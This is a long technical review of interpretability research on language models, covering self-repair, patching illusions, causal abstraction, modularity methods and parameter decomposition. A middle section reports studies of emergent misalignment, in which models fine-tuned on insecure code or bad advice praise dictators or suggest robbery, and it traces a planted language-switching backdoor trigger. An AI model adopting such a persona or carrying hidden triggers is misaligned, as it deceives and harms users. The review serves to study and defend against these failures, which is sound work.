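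To explain the backup heads, Rushing and Nanda suggest that a transformer improves its prediction step by step. An early part of the model produces a signal that a name is needed, and the first head able to supply one does so and cancels the signal. If that head is missing, the signal stays and a later head responds to it. Their evidence is that the backup name movers copy names in other text, and also do so in this task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, "name mover" and "backup" describe the order in which similar heads can respond to the signal, rather than two distinct modules.

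The explanation does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda mention informally that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements. They also leave open how much of the apparent repair arises because ablation puts the model in states that never occurred in training.

### A direction that only works when patched

Self-repair can hide a part that the model uses, but patching can also make it look as if the model uses a part that it doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction within a layer instead of the whole layer.

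If v is a direction of length 1, patching along it from input A into input B gives

new activation = activation on B + (v · activation on A − v · activation on B)v

This replaces the component of B's activation along v and leaves the rest unchanged. In an invented example with two units, the activation is (−1, 0) on B and (1, 0) on A. The first number differs between the inputs, but later parts of the network read only the second, which is always 0 when the network runs normally. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the choice between A and B, which the network makes through another path.

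Now let v point diagonally, at (1, 1)/√2. The patch adds (1, 1) to B's activation and produces (0, 1). The second unit, normally inactive, is now active and can change the output.

| Patched from A into B | New activation | Value that later parts read |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal combines two units. The first carries information but has no influence. The second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, has influence but carries no information. A search for the direction with the strongest effect may well find such a combination, even though patching the whole layer has no effect.

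Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the "Mary" and "John" task. They studied the feed-forward block of layer 8 (counting from zero), which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this block. It has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. The donor sentence had the two names in the opposite order, and a successful patch would make the model answer "John".

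| Patched activations | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

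In the middle column, 100% means that neither name is ahead on average, and a negative value means that the patch helped the right answer. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, as in the two-unit example. In the residual stream, removing the part that the name movers cannot read makes little difference.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. That effect could not have come from anything the block had learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model has computed so far at a position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking any direction by means other than its effect on the answer.

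The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they found directions along which patching changed the stated location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part or patched the whole feed-forward block. They also showed that, in many layers, a well-known method that edits facts by changing a block's weights is nearly equivalent to patching along such a direction. This could explain why the method works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

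### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the term "illusion" and argue that the patches reveal real facts about the network's geometry. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to a tiny network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value clearly carries the signal, so patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5.

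But the direction of that third value also has a part that cannot affect the output. When Wu and colleagues remove this part, the patch changes the output only to 1.8, so 20% of the effect remains. The test would reject the unit that carries the signal, so a large disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

They also doubt that the experiment on GPT-2 small found anything that could mislead. The patch changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find the position signal. The logit difference can exaggerate weak effects, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the difference between two names without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a direction that consistently removes nearly half the difference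 could matter even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues criticise training a separate direction for each pair of facts, because such a direction may learn only to return the donor's answer and fail on any other pair.

The two groups agree more than their dispute suggests. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 had the predicted effect in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for a direction in the feed-forward block. The reply weakens the test based on the disconnected part, but the failed patch of the whole block and the success with random weights are still good reasons not to treat the block as a module for name position.

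Wu and colleagues also found that a direction trained in any single head of layer 8 had the predicted effect in 0% of cases, and one trained on the two most important heads together had it in less than 20%. They conclude that the position signal is spread over many heads. The heads in Wang and colleagues' original circuit are still the most important, but they are not enough to control the signal reliably.

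### When any network fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. In the name task, the algorithm might have a variable for whether the repeated name comes first. An experimenter sets this variable to its value for another sentence, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network then give the same answer. The share of cases in which the answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The 4.2% and 70% above are both interchange intervention accuracies.

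To make the corresponding change, the experimenter needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, in effect a rotation of the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

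They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm perfectly. The main assumptions are that different inputs lead to different activations and that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can contain the whole algorithm even if the network doesn't, because the map can identify the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and translate a changed variable into activations that make the network produce the required output.

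Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with untrained language models, whose weights were still random. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the "Mary" and "John" task. The maps could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. An earlier study had found that the first layer of a small network matched an algorithm more easily than later layers did. In a separate experiment with small networks, this difference vanished when the maps were more powerful. The apparent location of a variable can therefore depend on the map as much as on the network.

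Restricting the maps in advance, for example to linear ones, avoids this result and makes high accuracy informative again. But there is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to balance the maps' complexity against their accuracy.

A linear map can mislead too, since the diagonal direction in the two-unit example is linear. An experimenter needs to test the map on new sentences and check that the intact network uses the directions the map picks out. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network is a useful random control, because any accuracy it reaches cannot come from the network's training. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as a language model trains, so how simple the map can be may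 tell us more about what the model has learned than accuracy alone.

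## A misaligned persona in fine-tuned language models

The "Mary" and "John" task tests one small behaviour that an experimenter can score from a single token. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can change behaviour on many subjects at once. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

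According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In a control, they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and most of the general misalignment disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain the change.

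One possible explanation is that the model contains a sub-policy for harmful answers, which the bad examples strengthen. If so, removing that sub-policy should reduce general misalignment without changing the narrow trained behaviour (such as writing insecure code) or the model's ordinary abilities.

### A persona feature in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a part. They found that fine-tuning on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance also causes misalignment, as insecure code does. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers scored models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

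To find the part, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They compared the features' average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad examples and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they searched for the highest steering strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They chose the ten of these 40 with the strongest effect.

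Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters in web text, and is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They plot the sizes of these effects but don't give the numbers. The suppression is the more independent test, because they selected the features mainly for causing misalignment in the original model.

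As with the subgoal controllers, steering could have created a behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. But a separate measurement suggests that fine-tuning uses this feature. When Wang and colleagues added the feature to the original model without training it, the model became better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice. Strengthening the persona is therefore an easy way for fine-tuning to fit the bad examples.

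The "persona" is better described as several related features with partly different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Different training sets also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

### One direction in several models

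Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a simpler method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They subtracted a fine-tuned model's average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones, which gave a single direction in the residual stream. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned.

Nadaf reports that removing the direction at every layer lowered one model's misalignment from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone lowered it to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This is good evidence that the models share a part, because the direction was not fitted to those two models.

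Directions extracted separately from different models were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.8 in all but four layers. But all the models were fine-tuned from the same original model, so the result doesn't show that independently trained models would share a direction. Soligo and colleagues noted that a single effective direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

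Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual sparse-autoencoder features in four other models, all with public weights. Steering raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models and lowered them to near their original levels in misaligned ones.

### What happens to the narrow behaviour

These interventions may have lowered general misalignment by erasing what the model learned from the bad examples, or by making it worse overall. The cap on incoherence in the GPT-4o experiment guards against garbled text, but a model that writes coherently may still have lost other abilities.

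Wang and colleagues did partly separate the general behaviour from the narrow one, but with more training instead of steering. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps on correct examples. Misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. But by the end of longer retraining runs, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice had suppressed the general misalignment more fully than the narrow behaviour. Retraining changes many weights, however, so this result doesn't identify a part responsible for either.

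Nadaf tested a specific part of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and scored both behaviours. He found the part before any harmful fine-tuning by running the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. In each of four fields, including medicine and code, he kept the four directions that best captured this difference. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

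He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at three layers. General misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without the removal and 27.5% when he removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. But the score for the narrow trained behaviour, giving bad advice in the training field, fell from 0.902 to zero.

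Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, used a similar method with other Qwen2.5 models. In one of their experiments, as Nadaf describes it, removing a persona direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning reduced general misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while the model kept its narrow coding skill. With a random direction of matched size, the rate was 4.4%.

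The effect table gives scores before and after each perturbation. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Perturbation | General misalignment | Narrow behaviour | Ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature subtracted from fine-tuned GPT-4o | Suppressed | — | At most 10% of answers incoherent |
| Single direction removed after fine-tuning | 17% to 0.25% | — | — |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% to 0.0% | 0.902 to 0.000 | Coherence 85.9 to 96.3 |
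| Same subspace removed only after fine-tuning | Falls by 36% | — | — |
| Persona direction removed throughout low-rank fine-tuning | 4.75% to 1.6% | Coding skill kept | — |

The third row has large effects in two columns, so it doesn't show a clean separation. But the two scores aren't independent, because Nadaf judged both behaviours on the same alignment scale, and anything that makes the model's answers more benign lowers both scores. Giving reckless medical advice may also be an instance of the general behaviour rather than a separate skill. Insecure code is a better test case because an experimenter can check it for vulnerabilities without judging whether its author seems malicious.

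Nadaf's random control is also weak because the random subspace had as many dimensions as the persona subspace but may have carried much less of the model's activity. Removing a subspace that carries more activity could disrupt training more, whatever the subspace represents. Nadaf partly addressed this by removing only the part of the persona subspace that didn't overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant role, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

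### How much remains, and how it comes back

Nadaf's subspace had a much smaller effect when he removed it from a model that had already been fine-tuned. Misalignment fell by 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment, but they used a direction taken from a misaligned model and removed it at every layer, whereas Nadaf used a subspace taken from the untouched model and removed it at only three layers. The remaining misalignment may therefore come from other parts of the model, or it may have remained because Nadaf's intervention was weaker.

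The subspace is also not a set of weights that an engineer could delete. When Nadaf stopped certain weights from changing along it during training, general misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. In another test, he edited the weights of an already misaligned model so that they no longer wrote directly to the subspace. When he extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the space he had cleared, and steering brought the misalignment back at the same strength as before.

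*BLOCK-EM* (2026), by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, describes a penalty that keeps a few chosen features close to their original values during fine-tuning. The penalty suppressed general misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task, which is closer to the desired separation than Nadaf's result. With longer training, however, misalignment could return, and tests showed that it did so through changes earlier in the network that bypassed the blocked features. Unlike the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which compensate as soon as a part is missing, this bypass developed through further training.

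Steering away from a persona during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, while subtracting random directions left it at or below the original rate. The pattern held across three training seeds. They attribute the increase to training overcompensating for the constant subtraction. Subtracting a fixed vector differs from removing a direction because it can push the direction's contribution far below zero, whereas removal sets it to zero.

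### Different data, different directions

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after fine-tuning each model on different datasets. They found that the direction depends a good deal on the training data, which it should not if one part carried emergent misalignment in general.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
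|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The first result agrees with Soligo and colleagues, but the directions for insecure code and medical advice are essentially unrelated. The third result suggests that much of the difference comes from format, since the advice has the same content. Changing the format also lowered misalignment rates by 52.5% on average.

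Li and colleagues then removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, and its misalignment increased. Removing the model's own direction reduced it. If the two directions were unrelated, that would explain why removing the insecure-code direction didn't reduce misalignment, but not why misalignment increased. The insecure-code direction may overlap with something that normally restrains harmful answers.

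They also question the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the training examples in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets, using the best layer for each. Prompting a model to act as an evil character produced no such pattern.

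This is evidence against a simple switch, but a persona feature could also become more active on prompts that resemble the training data. The distance measure predicts where misalignment will appear but doesn't identify its cause. Li and colleagues also used a model to judge the answers, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

It is also unclear whether general and narrow misalignment use different directions. Wang and colleagues, summarising Soligo and colleagues' work, mention separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment, which suggests some specialisation. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that fine-tuning changed activations in similar ways on training prompts and on general evaluation prompts. The subspaces of these changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree. This makes it less likely that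 general and narrow misalignment use completely separate parts of the network, though overlapping subspaces can still contain directions with different effects.

The training method also affects how misaligned a model becomes. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misalignment after low-rank fine-tuning but only 0.3% after updating all the weights. The same data moved the model towards the persona direction in low-rank fine-tuning and away from it when all the weights were updated.

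Low rates like these also make the experiments hard to compare. Nadaf's own fine-tuned models did not reproduce the original contrast. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Better scoring may help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores eight misaligned behaviours separately, also reports capability, coherence and refusals, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

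### A behaviour with a known switch

Emergent misalignment has no single input that turns it on, so experimenters must infer the responsible part from average differences. A backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in a model through its training data, is easier to trace because it appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The trigger, three Latin words placed after an English text, makes the model continue in French.

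They measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. With the trigger, the model favoured French on 98 of 100 prompts. With the trigger's nine tokens in random order, it did so on only 12. The scrambled trigger is a good control because it contains the same tokens but rarely switches the language.

For activation patching, they replaced the trigger's input vectors with noise, restored activations from the intact run, and calculated

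recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (intact score − corrupted score) × 100%

The trigger's effect passed through the model in three stages. In the early layers (3 to 7), attention heads gathered information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the text, where the model predicts the next token. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect recovered by patching. The signal then stayed at that position through the middle layers. In the final layer, the feed-forward block turned it into higher scores for French words, and patching this block alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

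Linear probes missed most of this path. They correctly identified ordinary French text at every layer, but classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger signal is at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. The evidence for this is weak, because they could not find a stable direction for French in many of those layers, but the patching results still show that the signal was present.

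Some results depend on the corruption method. Noise often made the model produce garbled text, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Recovery at the later layers hardly changed, but at layer 3 it rose from 1% with noise to 47% with words. The noise had apparently damaged the inputs that later attention heads needed to assemble the signal.

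Corrupting the last position at any layer eliminated the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues call this position a bottleneck. The result was partly expected, because the last position holds one of the trigger's tokens in the earliest layers, and the model computes its prediction from that position in the final layer. The result in the middle layers is more informative, because the signal could have stayed at the other trigger positions until a later layer.

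Even when the path is known, the behaviour may not be separable, because the last position also carries everything else the model needs to predict the next token. Corrupting that position sometimes produced nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this damage systematically or test how well the model could still write ordinary French, and they leave open whether the trigger's signal can be separated from the normal signal.

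## Making parts separable by training or by decomposing weights

If training didn't separate the parts of a network, a more careful perturbation can't separate them either. This may be why the trigger's signal in Gaperon-8B is hard to isolate. One response is to train a network so that it develops separate parts. Another is to look for a better way to divide a trained network whose layers, heads and units don't match separate jobs.

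### Making long connections expensive

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained small reinforcement learning agents with a penalty that favours local wiring. In the first task, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4-by-4 grid. In the second, it must reach a goal on the same size of grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third puts the obstacles and goal on a 3-by-3-by-2 grid. The agent observes the positions of objects relative to itself and chooses a direction. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return is its success rate.

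The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Soligo and colleagues give every unit a position on a plane, with neighbouring layers a distance of 1 apart and each layer spread over a width of 1. During training they add

connection cost = λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

where w is a weight, d is the distance between the two units it connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance ranges from 1 to about 1.41, so d − 0.95 is 0.05 for a connection straight ahead and 0.46 for one that crosses the whole width, about nine times as much. The logarithm also favours a few strong weights over many weak ones. Leaving distance aside, two weights of size 1 cost 1.39 and a single weight of size 2 costs 1.10.

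A useful connection might disappear only because it started out long. To prevent this, the training procedure regularly swaps the positions of the ten most strongly connected units in each layer wherever a swap lowers the penalty. After 4 million steps, the experimenters removed all very small weights and trained for another 2 million steps without the penalty.

As λ increased, the network split into groups of units, with each group connecting positions along one axis to the actions that move the agent along it. The same training on Pong, where the paddle moves along a single axis, produced only one group.

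These modules divide movement by direction rather than separating the choice of a goal from movement towards it, which the experiments on the simulated rat and HRM tried to do. In the key task, both modules used the input that identifies the correct key, at every value of λ, so the choice of key was never isolated in one module.

In the obstacle tasks the modules became fully independent at high λ, but the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. These changes are probably related, because an obstacle blocks the agent only if it matches the agent's path on every axis, and a module that receives a single axis can't determine whether a move is safe. Part of the separation may therefore have come from losing the ability to avoid obstacles, which requires both modules.

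### Finding the modules automatically

Larger networks would be too complex to divide by eye, so Soligo and colleagues adapted the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in a network, which are groups of nodes more strongly connected to each other than expected by chance. In a layered network, though, the algorithm often splits a module at each layer and groups inputs from different modules together.

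Their version starts from the Louvain groups and merges neighbouring ones for as long as the sum of two scores rises. One score is isolation:

isolation = weight inside the module / (weight inside + weight crossing its border)

averaged over all modules. The other compares the grouping with a second one, based on which units' activations rise and fall together. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance. At λ = 0.07, averaged over the three tasks, the adapted algorithm raised isolation from 0.73 to 0.95 and agreement from 0.31 to 0.63.

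The algorithm merges groups to raise these two scores, so their improvement is weak evidence that the modules do separate jobs. Perturbation is a more independent test.

### Negation and saturation

Soligo and colleagues perturbed one module at a time by changing its parameters, then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. In saturation, they set every parameter in the module to −50, which was meant to disable it. In negation, they reversed the sign of every parameter. The table shows how saturation changed the directions in which an agent moved on the three-dimensional grid.

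| Saturated module | Up or down | Left or right | Forward or backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Module 0 | 41% | 53% | 6% |
| Module 1 | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Module 2 | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Saturating each module removed most movement along a different axis, which is close to what a clean separation would produce. The other effects in the table are harder to interpret because each row adds up to 100%. Saturating module 2 nearly halved the share of left and right moves, but this could happen without any damage to the left-right module if the agent got stuck moving forward and backward.

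Soligo and colleagues also conclude that the remaining modules still made sensible decisions, because a smaller share of actions ended in failure after saturation. The remaining modules may well have worked normally, but this measure isn't good evidence of it. The paper's figures imply that the average episode grew from about 3 steps to about 25 when module 0 was saturated, so failures per action could fall even though failures per episode rose from 23% to 60%.

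Negation has a different effect on movement. After the negation of module 0, the share of forward and backward moves rose from 36% to 84%, and almost none of these moves reached the goal. The module still responds to the goal's position, but it now pushes the agent the wrong way. (The network has three layers of weights, so in a simplified linear version without constant terms, three reversals would reverse the output. With two layers they would cancel.)

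Saturating a module stops it from contributing useful moves along its axis, which tests how well the agent does without it. The agent can still succeed if it happens to be level with the goal on that axis. Negating a module steers the agent away from the goal even when the other modules are right, so it tests how much harm a wrong module can do. In HRM, zeroing a state differed from replacing it with one from another puzzle in much the same way.

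| Network | λ | Return when intact | Average after saturation | Average after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, three dimensions | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Keys, strong penalty | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Keys, weak penalty | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

For the first network, Soligo and colleagues report that return fell by 73% after negation and 36% after saturation, though the returns they list for saturation give a drop of about 40%. In the network with the weak penalty, saturation did more harm than negation. The modules there are less isolated, so the extreme value of −50 probably disturbs units outside the target module, whereas negation keeps every weight at its usual size. If so, saturation is a good way to disable a module only when the module is already well separated. The intervention tables include no random control.

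The separation also reduces performance. By the time modules appeared, average return had fallen by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8% in the key task. Return generally fell further as λ increased, and with a strong enough penalty both the sparse structure and the return collapsed. Training took 17% longer, but the finished networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

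### Choosing which units learn from which examples

A connection cost leaves it to training to decide what the modules do. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead chose in advance which units learn from which examples. Gradient routing blocks some of the errors that training sends backward through the network, using a mask m that can be different for every example:

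x = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

Here a is a unit's activation, and stop passes the activation forward but blocks errors coming back. If the mask m is 1, the unit learns from the example as usual, and if m is 0, errors arriving at this point don't change the weights that produced the activation. Either way x equals a, so the mask affects what the unit learns without changing the network's current output. Training for the simulated rat also blocked errors, but at one fixed boundary in the network.

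Cloud and colleagues applied this to an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with two squares that end an episode, called Diamond and Ghost. They wanted the agent to go to Diamond, but in many episodes the training procedure couldn't identify which square it had reached. The agent could see which squares would be identified, so it could learn to go to Diamond only when its choice would be identified.

The policy network had two expert networks, which both received the whole state of the grid, and a gating network that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached an identified square, only one of the two experts, the one for that square, learned from the episode, and the gate learned to use it. In all other episodes, the whole network learned normally. After training, Cloud and colleagues switched off the Ghost expert.

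The resulting agent went to Diamond even when neither square was identifiable. When each square was identifiable 5% of the time, it performed about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision. At 1%, it still did better than those methods. An agent trained with a penalty for reaching an identified Ghost learned to avoid Ghost when it was identifiable, but went to it when it was close and not identifiable.

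Here an experimenter can remove one goal and keep the other, which Mini and colleagues couldn't do for the maze mouse's tendency to go to the corner. But both experts receive the whole state, so each can learn its own way of moving, and the experiment separates two nearly complete policies rather than a goal from the movements that serve it. Learning to move twice takes little training when moving means taking a step on a grid. If both goals required walking on four legs, each expert might have to learn to walk, or the designers would have to put walking in a shared part. Cloud and colleagues also acknowledge that the method requires the remaining part to behave coherently alone, which won't be true of every network.

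### How a few labels can move a whole subject

Gradient routing often moves more than the labelled examples into the chosen units. In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues confined what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in 13 layers. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

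In an effect called absorption, once the chosen units have learned something useful, they also help with related examples that have no label. This reduces the model's errors on those examples, so training does less to make other units learn the same thing. A comparison supports this explanation. In a model with separate experts for labelled and unlabelled text, only one of which was active at a time, removing the expert for the labelled subject worked only if every example had a label, because otherwise the other expert learned the subject too.

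In their largest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words connected with virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They then removed these units and trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair the general damage. Finally, they trained it for up to 20 steps on two virology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. The table shows the increase in loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

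| Text | Right after removal | After both rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Right after removal, the model's performance fell more on ordinary text than on virology. An effect table made at that point would suggest that the units weren't specialised. Evidence of specialisation appeared only after retraining, when the model had recovered most of what it had lost on ordinary text but was still worse at virology than before the removal.

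This suggests that the remaining units could quickly make up for any general abilities lost with the removed units, but not for all the lost knowledge of virology. Part of the difference may be because the model had much more ordinary text than virology to recover from. In smaller models that wrote children's stories, performance on the stories they were meant to keep fell in proportion to the amount of data routed. The results also depend heavily on the choice of data, units and mask values.

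### From whole sets of weights to small pieces

Both training methods must be applied before the network learns its behaviour, whereas parameter decomposition works on a network that is already trained. It defines the parts by whether they can be removed. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a new version of parameter decomposition to every attention and feed-forward matrix of a small language model.

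The first of the method's three versions, attribution-based parameter decomposition (January 2025), treated a network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which should be needed for any one input. It estimated how much each part mattered from how sensitive the output was to it. But each part had as many weights as the whole network, so the method was impractical for large models.

In June 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these with much smaller pieces, each inside a single weight matrix. It also trained a second network to predict which pieces could be removed on each input, and tested the predictions with random removals. This worked in toy models. In language models, however, Bushnaq and colleagues found that an optimiser could pick combinations of supposedly removable pieces that, when removed, left the output worse than random. Their 2026 version therefore also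 trains against removals chosen to do damage.

The language model they studied has four layers and 67 million parameters. Each layer has six weight matrices, four for attention and two in the feed-forward block, and they wrote each of these 24 matrices as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It multiplies the vector u by the amount of the direction v in its input. Δ is what the pieces don't capture, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces don't have to line up with units or attention heads. The 24 matrices could have up to 38,912 pieces in total, and 9,972 were in use after training.

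### Causal importance and the loss

The second network gives every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A value of 1 means that the model needs the piece there, and 0 means that the piece can be removed completely or partly without changing the output. During training, each piece is multiplied by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is always 1 and the piece stays as it is. If g is 0, then m can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.3, the piece can shrink to 30% of its size but no further. The model runs with these reduced pieces, and its predictions should stay close to the original ones.

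The values of r vary independently, so the unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination. If one piece adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant if the test only removed all unimportant pieces together. But removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both count as important when pieces must be removable in any combination.

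Requiring every combination also prevents two redundant pieces from both being rated unimportant. If either piece is enough for the right answer, as with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, removing both will cause an error, so at least one needs a high importance. The other can still be rated unimportant, so a description based only on important pieces could leave out the backup.

The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

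| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is chosen to do as much damage as possible | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random | 0.5 |
| Importance | High causal importance, added up over all pieces | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important at many positions | 0.0001 |
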